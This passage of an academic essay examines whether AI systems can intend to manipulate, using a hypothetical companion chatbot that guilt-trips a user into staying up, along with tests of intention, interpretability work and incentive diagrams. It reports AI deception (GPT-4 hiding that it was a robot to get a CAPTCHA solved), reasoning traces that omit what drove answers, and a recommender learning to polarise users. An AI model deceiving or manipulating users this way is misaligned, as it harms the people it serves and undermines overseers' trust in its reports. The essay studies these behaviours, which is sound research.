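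The scammer probably does not read most of the messages, but he intends every one of them to make a parent believe something false. In Tarsney's example, by contrast, a political campaign uses a language model to write and send individual text messages, some of which may be misleading without any staff member knowing or intending it. Suppose one message falsely tells a pensioner that the rival candidate will cut her pension. The staff have not read it either, but they would have been content with accurate messages, whereas the scammer's plan works only if his targets believe something false.

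The campaign staff therefore intended to persuade but not to mislead. They resemble an honest canvasser who passes on a wrong figure. Baron's definition might still apply if they wanted the pensioner's vote and were reckless about how they got it, for instance if they suspected that the model exaggerated and decided not to check. If they carefully checked a large sample and found nothing wrong, it is hard to call them even reckless, yet the pensioner has read the same false message. In Klenk's example of an advertisement made with generative AI, the intent is easy to locate because a person chose pictures of "foreign"-looking people to stir up racial hatred.

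Tarsney wants a standard for AI-generated content that does not use the mental states of developers or prompters as proxies for those of the system. The main reason is practical, since a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. That is a good reason for regulators to look at effects, but it does not settle whether the campaign manipulated the pensioner or only misinformed her.

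### Designs that nobody chose

Web companies often show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users to see which sells more, a method called A/B testing. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, a chapter from Harry Brignull's 2023 book on deceptive interfaces, describes tools from Facebook and Google that automate this for advertisements. The advertiser supplies several variations and starts the test. The tool measures which one gets the most clicks, then shows that one to everybody.

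Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) uses automated testing to argue against intention-based theories. In its example, an unsuspecting designer wants a website that is "good" in some vague sense, and the automated process installs a version with dark patterns, features that trick or pressure users, such as a subscription that is very tedious to cancel. Many people would call the result manipulative, although the designer lacked the bad intention that these theories require.

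With the tools that Brignull describes, a human still provides the variations. If the winning advertisement falsely claims that only two rooms are left, somebody wrote that line, presumably knowing what it was for. One can then find the intent in the copywriter, even if the advertiser who started the test never noticed the line. But a variation can exploit people even if nobody designed it to. A designer might move the "cancel" link to the bottom of a page only because the top looks crowded, and the page might win the test because fewer customers find the link.

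Generative models can also replace the copywriter. In 2023, Brignull imagined a system that would take an open-ended brief, write its own copy, publish its own pages and keep optimising them. Brignull argued that without ethical or legal limits, deceptive patterns would be "inevitable", because they are common, easy to build and usually get more clicks than honest designs. Current AI agents can do such work. Brignull also pictures a junior designer who asks an AI tool for a cookie-consent box that encourages people to opt in. The tool produces a deceptive one because it learned from websites full of them. This resembles version C, where the reproach comes from the training text.

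Klenk observes that the influence in automated testing is not an accident, because the person who runs the test aims to affect customers. But that person does not intend the way the effect comes about. To adapt an example from Fogg, suppose an umbrella manufacturer owns a machine that varies the weather and keeps whatever sells the most umbrellas, and after some months the result is constant drizzle. The manufacturer did not choose drizzle, but it did want whatever weather would sell umbrellas, so calling the drizzle either planned or accidental would be misleading. If wanting an effect and not caring how one gets it is enough for manipulation, as it roughly is for Baron, then automated testing can have a human manipulator, but it cannot if a manipulator must choose a particular means or wish to cause a mistake.

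### A company's aim and one user's evening

In November 2017, Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, described how he and others had built social media. Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook* quotes him as saying that they aimed to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". He said that likes and comments would give people "a little dopamine hit" and lead them to post more, which exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". He also said that the creators understood this consciously and did it anyway.

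This comes close to a confession, because Parker named an effect that the creators wanted and a means of achieving it, and said they knew the means worked by exploiting a weakness. He also said that he did not know whether he had really understood the consequences, and mentioned the unintended effects of a network that grows to a billion or more users. The two remarks are compatible, since people can know how they are holding someone's attention without foreseeing what this will do to society. Both are limited as evidence, though, because they are one founder's recollection of what a whole group had thought, and by then he called himself "something of a conscientious objector" to social media.

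Klenk doubts that even such an admission settles what happened to an individual user, because the connection between Parker's intention, or "the company's", and the influence on one person is "tenuous and probably opaque". If a man stayed up until midnight in 2017 looking at his friends' photographs on Facebook, it is not obvious that Parker's intentions explain why, since many engineers had changed the site after Parker's time there.

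Distance cannot be the whole problem, because the scammer has no particular parent in mind either. The important question is whether the influence came about in the way someone intended. Philosophers of action discuss cases in which a person gets the intended result by accident. In one, a man on his way to buy poison to kill his uncle runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He has killed his uncle, but he has not carried out his plan. If the man on Facebook stays up because he keeps checking for likes, the plan that Parker described worked on him roughly as intended, but it probably did not if he stays up to follow a quarrel between his cousins. An outsider may have no way of telling which it was.

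In version A, the deployer wanted users who said goodbye to feel bad and stay, the model followed the instruction, and the woman felt bad and stayed. The employee who wrote the prompt had never heard of her, but the plan covered any user who tried to leave. An investigator should still check that the instruction made a difference. Version C shows that a model can pick up this kind of reproach from human writing alone, so the deployer might have asked for something the model would have done anyway. The investigator could run the same conversation many times without the instruction. If the reproach appears just as often, the deployer still had a manipulative intention, but it does not explain why the model reproached her.

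The developer in version B also got the longer use it wanted. Without its choice of reward there would have been no reproach, so its aim is part of the explanation. But the developer expected people to stay because they enjoyed the company, and the woman stayed because she felt guilty. As with the uncle, someone intended the result but not the way it came about. As long as the staff do not know about the reproach, they do not intend to manipulate anyone. They may be reckless if they noticed that rewarding minutes of use could encourage guilt trips and went ahead anyway, and on Baron's account that could be enough for manipulation. If they looked for such problems with reasonable care and found none, they are not even reckless. Anyone who still thinks the woman was manipulated must then either find the intention in the system itself or accept that manipulation does not require one.

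## Testing whether the system itself has an intention

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can intend anything, largely because they disagree about what an intention requires. To most people it seems obvious that a chatbot intends nothing. If they are right, and nobody at the company meant to make the woman feel guilty, then there was no intention behind the reproach in versions B, C and D. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this dispute with tests that an investigator can run on a system without first deciding whether it has a mind.

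### What it takes to intend something

The common-sense view has academic support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as if they were human, finds no strong evidence that they have the forms of agency people sometimes attribute to them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. On this view, "I should be used to it by now" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it, even though it makes the woman feel guilty. A reader who is sure that the words do mean something can instead conclude either that meaning does not need these intentions or that the model has some.

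Interpretationists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, use a less demanding test. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarise the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. The usual example is a chess program. Most people would predict its moves better by supposing that it wants to win than by studying its code, and interpretationists think that is all it means for the program to want to win. *What Does ChatGPT Want?: An Interpretationist Guide*, a 2025 preprint by Goldstein and Lederman, applies this approach to chatbots.

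Lederman and Mahowald admit that the view is stark and perhaps counterintuitive, but they think it is rational to give it some credence. They also argue that language models can use new names to refer to new things, and that on an interpretationist view this is direct evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions.

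Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder position, described in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). They point out that people literally mean it when they say that chatbots answer questions, and argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. So if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. This argument probably puts too much weight on how people talk. We also say that a ticket machine refuses a coin, but we don't conclude that the machine has beliefs or intentions.

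Representationalists hold that an intention must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, assess language models by both standards. They find quite strong evidence that the models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs, desires and intentions.

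The main difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If a man begged you to stay when you said "I'm going" but cheerfully waved you off when you said "I'm off", you would stop explaining his behaviour by what he wanted. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs, which do not always express what the model believes. The first reply would be enough for the goodnight case, because a system can intend to keep someone up even if the intention lasts only one evening. But it does not help if the reproach depends on which synonym the woman typed.

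Goldstein and Levinstein find more promising evidence of intention in coding agents, which divide a large task into parts, write a plan, test their work and try something else when it fails. They give three reasons for caution. The agents' goals come from a user's instructions, each session starts without memories of the last, and training leaves a patchwork of tendencies rather than a clear order of goals. The first reason seems weak, since a thug hired to break a window gets his goal from somebody else and still intends to break it. The second is weaker when an app keeps notes on its users between conversations. The third is more serious, because a reproach that comes from just one of these tendencies may not serve any goal.

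### Playing a character

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer another explanation of the instability. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, and of the underlying model as able to play many. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model can play the part of someone who has done this without choosing an object itself. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

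On this view, the sentence in version D is the character's thought rather than the model's. A novelist can write "If she feels guilty about going, she will stay" as the private thought of a clinging friend without wanting anyone to stay. The model was trained on many novels, and here it likewise writes both the character's thought and the dialogue.

But playing a part does not always excuse the player. A con man who plays a bank clerk deceives his victim, even though an actor who plays Iago deceives nobody in the audience. The con man has an aim outside the part, and people who hold the role-play view do not attribute such an aim to the model. Yet the woman is like the con man's victim, because the friend she is talking to affects her real evening.

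The character's aims may also influence how the system produces text. Carroll and colleagues cite contested evidence that models represent the hidden states of the people who produced their training text. If a model represents a speaker as wanting company, and this representation shapes the next words, then it affects the reply roughly as a wish for company affects a person's speech. In that case, it matters less whether we attribute the wish to the model or to the character.

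### Desires that a thermostat can have

Some philosophers would rather widen the concepts of belief and desire than argue about whether machines meet the human standard. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026), Berger proposes "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any states that play the right role in guiding a system's behaviour. The system acts to promote what it g-desires, given what it g-believes about its situation. A thermostat qualifies in a minimal way because one of its states tracks the room's temperature, another sets the target temperature, and together they switch the heating on.

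Berger accepts that a thermostat has generalised desires, though this may seem absurd, because the concepts are meant to be uncontroversial enough to apply to many machines, and the interesting differences lie in what a system's states are about. A thermostat has no states about what anybody believes, so it cannot deceive anyone. On Berger's definition, a system strategically deceives a person if its behaviour gives her a false belief, the system g-believes that the belief is false, and the behaviour results from a g-desire that she have it and a g-belief that the behaviour will produce it.

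The chatbot's claim to have "saved up so much" to tell the woman could meet this definition. An investigator would have to find a state that tracks whether anything had been saved up, and show that the system produced the reply because it would make her believe something false. Berger defines deception, not manipulation, but the same concepts could describe a guilt trip, in which the system would have to g-desire that she stay and g-believe that guilt will keep her there. The sentence in version D reads very much like that g-belief, but it counts as one only if it guides the reply, which a sentence in a log may not do.

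Berger prefers this approach to definitions based only on behaviour or its effects, such as Tarsney's, partly because those also cover simpler and less dangerous kinds of deception. This is a good reason for someone worried about systems that scheme, but it is less persuasive for a regulator of companion apps, who may care just as much about a simple mechanism that keeps thousands of people awake at night.

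### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of intention that can be applied directly to a machine's choices. In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one using causal models, which describe how a change in one thing leads to changes in others. Under their definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it acts in order to influence the matter in question, the outcome is possible given what it does, and no other possible outcome would be better for the agent. In 2022, Hal Ashton set out what a definition suitable for algorithms should do. He requires that an agent know what its actions can cause, and that an agent that intends an end also intend the steps by which it means to get there.

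Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention goes wrong in simple cases. For example, a recommendation algorithm might score points when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest score, though the algorithm cannot cause it. Under the definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, because that is the best outcome. It does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

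Ward and colleagues instead ask whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew that he would, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed without it.

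The same question applies to a companion chatbot, here with invented numbers. Suppose the chatbot scores 1 if the user stays and 0 if she leaves, and a guilt line lowers its score by 0.1, perhaps because some users complain. She stays with probability 0.2 after a plain goodbye and 0.5 after a guilt line.

| Reply | Chance that she stays | Cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt line | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
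| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Plain goodbye, if she were certain to stay as often as after the guilt line | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A chatbot that picks the option with the higher expected score uses the guilt line, which scores 0.4, over a plain goodbye, which scores 0.2. But if she were guaranteed to stay as often after a plain goodbye as after the guilt line, the plain goodbye would score 0.5 and the chatbot would choose it instead. The chatbot therefore uses the guilt line to make her stay, and by this definition it intends her to stay.

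The full definition also distinguishes between occasions. Suppose that on two of ten such evenings she would have stayed anyway, on three she stays only because of the guilt line, and on five she leaves whatever the chatbot writes. The chatbot intentionally causes her to stay only on those three evenings. (Guaranteeing that she stays on two of the three would be enough to bring the plain goodbye up to 0.4, but any of the three could be one of the two, so the definition covers them all.) In practice, an investigator may therefore be able to show that a chatbot uses guilt to keep people talking without being able to show that it intentionally kept this woman up on this evening.

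### Guilt as a means or a side effect

Several of the definitions of manipulation discussed earlier concern the method as well as the result, so it matters whether the chatbot also intends her to feel guilty. That depends on how the line works. Suppose it works only by making her feel guilty. If she would feel just as guilty after a plain goodbye, perhaps because she has been neglecting the app, the plain goodbye would keep her just as often and would score 0.5. The chatbot would then have no reason to use the guilt line, so her guilt is an intended means.

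Suppose instead that she stays because she is curious about what the chatbot had saved up, and the guilt makes no difference. Even if she were guaranteed to feel guilty, the plain goodbye would stay at 0.2 and the chatbot would still choose the guilt line, so her guilt is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

Most real replies probably work in more than one way. Suppose guilt alone would raise her chance of staying to 0.35, curiosity alone would do the same, and the two together would raise it to 0.5. Guaranteeing only one of them would then leave the plain goodbye below 0.4, but guaranteeing both would bring it above 0.4, so Ward and colleagues' definition counts both as intended. They compare this to someone who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but who would not have given for any one of these reasons alone.

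The answer also depends on how the system represents the situation. Ward and colleagues apply the definition to the agent's own representation of cause and effect, because an agent cannot intend an effect it does not know it can have. A chatbot might have learned only that certain words are followed by longer conversations. If it represents nothing corresponding to the user's guilt, it can intend her to stay but not to feel guilty. This is a real possibility in version B, where training favoured the reproach because of its results, whether or not the model represented why it worked.

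### Running the test on real systems

Investigators usually don't know how a system represents the world or what it is trying to maximise. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based on behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. A change is evidence that the system intended the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system would choose the best policy whichever outcomes were guaranteed, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. No real chatbot is that consistent, but they argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close enough for the test to be informative.

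They first apply it to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had found that a program trained on this version runs to the end even when the coin is directly in front of it. Getting the coin makes no difference to what the program does next, so it did not run to the end in order to get the coin, even though its training had rewarded it for getting the coin. A second program, trained with the coin in various places, passes the test because it goes to the coin wherever it is and then stops heading for the end.

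In version B, the developer rewarded long conversations, but that doesn't show that the model reproaches users in order to lengthen them. It may have learned to reproach users whenever they say goodbye, as the first CoinRun program learned to run to the right, and it might still reproach a user who had already agreed to stay.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for intentions by changing the prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised him to take the aspirin. In another test, they gave the model the goal of making a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana", but continued if he said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey",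 it first steered the conversation towards monkeys. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later turned the same definition into benchmarks and reported that language models can show consistent intentions.

These results are suggestive, but a change in behaviour is not always a sign of intention. A first-aid leaflet might read "Call an ambulance. If one is on its way, chew an aspirin." The advice depends on the situation, yet nobody would say that the leaflet intends anything. Ward and colleagues recognise that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Sensible adaptation by a model to hundreds of changes that nobody wrote down in advance is stronger evidence of intention than a leaflet's two branches.

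The test can also mislead when the sentence added to the prompt does more than guarantee the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of C-4 changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm.

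To test the goodnight chatbot, an investigator could leave the woman's message as it is and add to the system prompt that this user always chats for another twenty minutes after saying good night. If the reproach disappears, that is some evidence that the model used it to make her stay. The investigator could then replace the addition with something irrelevant, such as what she had for dinner, to check whether the reproach remains. Trying many wordings would help rule out that the model is reacting to a particular phrase.

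In version A, the deployer told the model to make users feel bad about leaving, so the model may reproach even a user who is certain to stay, and stop only when she already feels bad. The model would then intend her to feel guilty, while the deployer intends her to stay. In version C, the reproach might continue whatever the investigator guarantees, as one would expect of a habit of speech. But it might also stop when the user is certain to stay, because the model copies human writing, and characters in novels rarely sulk at guests who have agreed to stay. An interpretationist would then have to consider whether copying human writing had given the model an intention. Version C stipulates only that nobody instructed or rewarded the reproach, which does not rule out such an intention.

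### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model while it writes. In a 2025 preprint, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, asks whether anything in that activity resembles an intention. He explains the argument in *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Williams lists five typical features of an intention, several of them drawn from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention directs behaviour rather than describing the world, can concern the distant future as well as the next moment, can be more or less abstract, commits the agent to one course of action, and guides further planning.

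One candidate for an intention inside a model is the "function vector". If a prompt gives a model pairs of opposites such as rich and poor, followed by the word "up", the model answers "down". Researchers found an internal pattern, the function vector, that represents this task. When they inserted it while the model was processing the word "common", with no examples in the prompt, the model answered "rare". The pattern resembles an intention in that it both represents a kind of task and makes the model carry it out.

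Williams's other candidate comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how its model Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude began the second line. It helped produce the last word and influenced the words before it, so the model seems to have been writing towards a chosen ending.

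Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in many models. They could change the rhyme at the end of a line, and the words leading up to it, by altering the model's internal activity at the end of the previous line. The effect appeared in models with as few as a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This is good evidence that language models can plan beyond the next word. But if even small models plan in this way, planning alone is an undemanding test for intention.

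Williams finds the resemblance to intention weakest on commitment. While the representation of "rabbit" was active, so were those of other possible endings, such as "habit", and each influenced the line in a different way. The final choice involved some chance, so the poem might end differently on another run. Someone who intends to spend a holiday in Denmark normally no longer intends to spend it in Thailand, even if she would still like to go there. The model, by contrast, seems to lean towards several endings without settling on one. Williams concludes that the evidence is mixed and that a simple yes or no may not be the right answer.

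Williams's doubt about commitment may apply less strongly to version D. Each sentence a model writes in its chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. The model may have had several ways of answering the woman active at first, but it wrote down only one. Writing it down may settle how the model answers in the rest of the reply, somewhat as a decision settles what a person will do.

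Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that the tools for looking inside models are too fragile to identify beliefs and intentions on their own. They point out that a person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as a barrister may when she proceeds as if her client were innocent. The two states can look alike at any one moment, but they lead to different behaviour when the stakes or the setting change. Friedman and Duede recommend studying a model's behaviour in many realistic settings and using internal evidence alongside it.

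Researchers have begun to combine behavioural tests with study of a system's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with an agent that has to find its way across a grid, and notes that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. It will be harder to tell what an internal pattern is for in a conversation at bedtime, which lacks the grid's single destination and known best route.

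### The sentence in the log

Chains of thought are tempting evidence of intention because they are in plain English. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The testers had the model write out its reasoning, which included "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and it then sent the worker a deceptive reply.

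The paper describes this as at most analogous to an intention, since the goal of getting past the CAPTCHA came from the humans who ran the test. It still says the case challenges the claim that language models cannot form intentions to communicate, because the model came up with the deception itself. In version D, nobody instructed the model to keep the woman talking, so both the aim and the method would have to come from somewhere else, such as the model's training or the character it is playing.

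Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. These models are from early 2025, but the result suggests that a log with no sign of manipulative intent doesn't prove there was none. The model in version B could have learned to use guilt to lengthen conversations and still write nothing about it.

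Version D raises the opposite worry, that the log names a cause that played no part. Asking the chatbot afterwards whether it meant to make her feel guilty would not settle this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. In its experiments, researchers planted representations of known concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models about their states. The models sometimes noticed and correctly named the planted concepts, but only in certain scenarios.

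It would be better to replace "If she feels guilty about going, she will stay" with "She sounds tired and should get some sleep" and have the model write the reply again many times. If the reproach appears just as often, the original sentence was probably commentary, and version D gives no more evidence of intention than version C. If the reproach mostly disappears, the sentence helped to produce it. The investigator can then run Ward and colleagues' test, guaranteeing first that the woman will stay and then that she already feels guilty.

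If the reproach disappears in all of these tests, the system has a state that represents an end and a means, helps produce the reply, and loses its effect once the end is secure. Such a state would at least resemble an intention. On the looser reading of "intentional use of nonrational means", this would arguably be enough for manipulation, even if the system has no experience of wanting anything.

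Noggle's 1996 definition would still require the system to aim to make the woman feel guiltier than it believes she should. The investigator could compare her ordinary goodbye with one in which she had promised to stay and hear the story, so that a little guilt would be warranted. If the model reproached her only when guilt was unwarranted, that would be a strong sign that it aims at misplaced guilt. The model seems more likely to reproach her in both cases. That would suggest indifference to whether she has reason to feel guilty, which is closer to the carelessness Klenk describes than to an intention to lead her astray.

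## Reading a purpose from the training objective

Even with full access to a chatbot, an investigator may be unable to tell whether it has anything like an intention. It is often easier to find out what the developer trained it to increase. In version B, the training code gives longer conversations a higher score, and an investigator can read that without knowing whether the chatbot has a mind. Some researchers therefore give the training objective part of the role that intention has in definitions written for people. They treat it as a quasi-intention, which gives behaviour a direction but is not a mental state.

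Biologists already reason this way when they call a hoverfly's yellow and black stripes deceptive. The fly does not plan to mislead birds, but the stripes became common because they look like a wasp's, and birds ate fewer of the flies that had them. Training a model is a little like this, since it makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but in training somebody specifies how behaviour is scored.

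### Whether the response benefits the system

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, start from a definition of deception used in research on animal signals, which requires that the receiver respond in a way that benefits the signaller. Their definition of manipulation has the same shape. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it, responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

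1. The communication bypassed her rational deliberation.
2. She adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
3. She was under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on her for not doing what it told her to.

The three reasons come from rival philosophical theories of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues join them with "or" because each theory seems to leave out some cases. For instance, a definition based on trickery doesn't cover emotional blackmail, while one based on pressure doesn't cover trickery. Their examples of manipulative behaviour include guilt-tripping and threatening to withdraw from the conversation.

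It is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator, but with a language model one can look at the training objective. A person's response benefits the system if it raises the reward or lowers the loss, the error score that training is designed to reduce. This definition does not require intent.

The benefit clause is meant to separate manipulation from error. Suppose a travel chatbot tells a user that her train leaves at 7.50 when it leaves at 7.40, so she misses it and has to take a taxi. If nothing in its training rewarded wrong times, the chatbot has made a mistake. If the developer rewarded it for taxi bookings, and wrong times led to more of them, "mistake" no longer seems the right word. Kenton and colleagues want this distinction because developers can change what a system gains from, but may never get rid of all its errors, which have many causes, including chance.

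Version B meets the definition fairly easily, and we don't have to decide whether the chatbot wanted anything. The developer rewarded long conversations, and the woman stayed after reading the reproach and felt guilty about something that did not call for guilt.

The developer may have finished training the model by the time she says good night, in which case her twenty minutes don't raise its score. Her response then benefits the system only in the sense that responses like hers raised its score in the past. Similarly, a hoverfly's stripes are deceptive because of what they did for earlier flies, even if this particular fly never meets a bird.

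Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad and may cover a picture of a smoker's lungs, a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that relies on the listener briefly believing something false. They accept this because, when safety is at stake, they would rather know about every such behaviour, including the harmless ones. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. Their definition suits a developer looking for things to check better than it suits a regulator, because a company that a regulator calls manipulative will reasonably take that as an accusation.

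### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues list four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can differ: incentive (whether influencing people raises the system's reward), intent, covertness (how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change her), and harm. Kenton and colleagues' definition uses incentive and some elements of harm but leaves out intent, whereas Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence combines intent with covertness.

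According to Carroll and colleagues, a system can manipulate without an incentive to do so. A neural network with random connections could produce a guilt trip by an extremely unlikely accident. More realistically, a model may have picked up manipulative phrases from its training text. An incentive also doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it, or may settle on some other behaviour that scores well enough.

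Carroll and colleagues consider defining manipulation as behaviour that is incentivised, covert and harmful, without requiring intent, but find this too lax. During reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, partly at random, to discover which score well. A companion chatbot's first reproach might be covert and harmful and might raise the reward, even though the chatbot produced it by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives.

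They describe intent in terms of how a system behaves, to avoid claims about machine minds. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes a full definition from an earlier version of their work, under which a system is manipulative if it behaves "as if" it were deliberately and covertly following an incentive to influence someone.

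This notion of intent combines regularity and planning, but a system can have the first without the second. Regularity is enough to solve the problem of the first random reproach, since it separates a reproach that occurs in one conversation out of ten thousand from one that occurs at most goodbyes. In version B the reproach is regular, but it might work like a reflex that the word "goodbye" sets off. If intent requires only regularity, version B qualifies. If the system must also behave as though it had worked out what guilt does to people, an investigator has to test for an intention in the system itself.

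Some researchers have instead proposed a cautious rule that counts all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. An incentive to influence people is therefore not wrong in itself, and whether the influence is wrong depends on how it works or what it does to them.

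### Drawing an incentive

Researchers can map a system's incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses boxes and arrows to show how the system's choices affect its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of box, or node. A decision node is something the system chooses, a utility node is what its training increases, and structure nodes are the other things that matter, such as what the user believes or feels. An arrow means that one thing affects another, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses.

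For a companion chatbot trained on minutes of use, the decision is the reply, the utility is the number of minutes, and the user's guilt is a structure node between them:

reply → guilt → minutes

A second route might run from the reply through her interest in the conversation to the minutes.

The diagram helps to show whether the system has anything to gain by controlling her guilt. If it does, it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The system has this incentive if the expected score would change when it used its choice to set her guilt separately, leaving everything else as it would be under its best policy. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score, X is her guilt, and X_d is the guilt she would feel if the system chose reply d. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.

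They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. We can therefore rule out an incentive without knowing any numbers. If guilt has no effect on the score, the chatbot has no incentive to control guilt, even if every reply makes people feel guilty. Finding a path shows only that there could be an incentive, not how strong it is or whether the trained system acts on it. Ward and colleagues point out that such an incentive concerns what the best policies would gain, whereas an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

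*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies these diagrams to a news feed. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for users' interests, which the system never observes. The designers want the path from a recommendation to a click, but because recommendations can change users' interests, the diagram also has a path from a recommendation, through those changed interests, to many later clicks.

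Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this second path "user tampering", and they distinguish a system that could learn it from one that exploits it. To define exploitation, they imagine repeating the training in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people later prefer. If the resulting system would recommend something different from the original in at least one situation, the original exploits user tampering. This test compares two trained systems, while Ward and colleagues' test puts one trained system into different situations.

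The researchers also tested a learning algorithm on simulated users. It made thirty recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Based on studies of social media, the researchers assumed that people who see material from the other side become keener on material from their own side.

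With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, and the users, who were now more partisan, clicked on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user in this way, so it recommended what he already preferred.

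The result shows that an algorithm rewarded only for clicks can discover and use a polarising effect, even though its objective does not include opinions. It does not show that real news feeds polarise people, because the researchers built the effect into the simulation. A cruder policy not aimed at polarising anyone received about as much reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising one.

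### One evening or six

The recommendations in the middle of that session make sense only because the algorithm was trained on the reward from the whole session. Judged by the next click alone, the right-wing articles would look like a mistake. The period over which training adds up the reward, often called the horizon, can therefore determine which behaviour the algorithm learns.

Suppose a user is about to end her evening chat with a companion chatbot, which can reply in one of two ways. A useful tip about something she mentioned keeps her for 5 more minutes that night and has no later effect. A remark that makes her feel guilty about leaving keeps her for only 3 more minutes, but it leaves her uneasy about neglecting the chatbot, and she stays 4 minutes longer on each of the next five evenings. These figures are invented.
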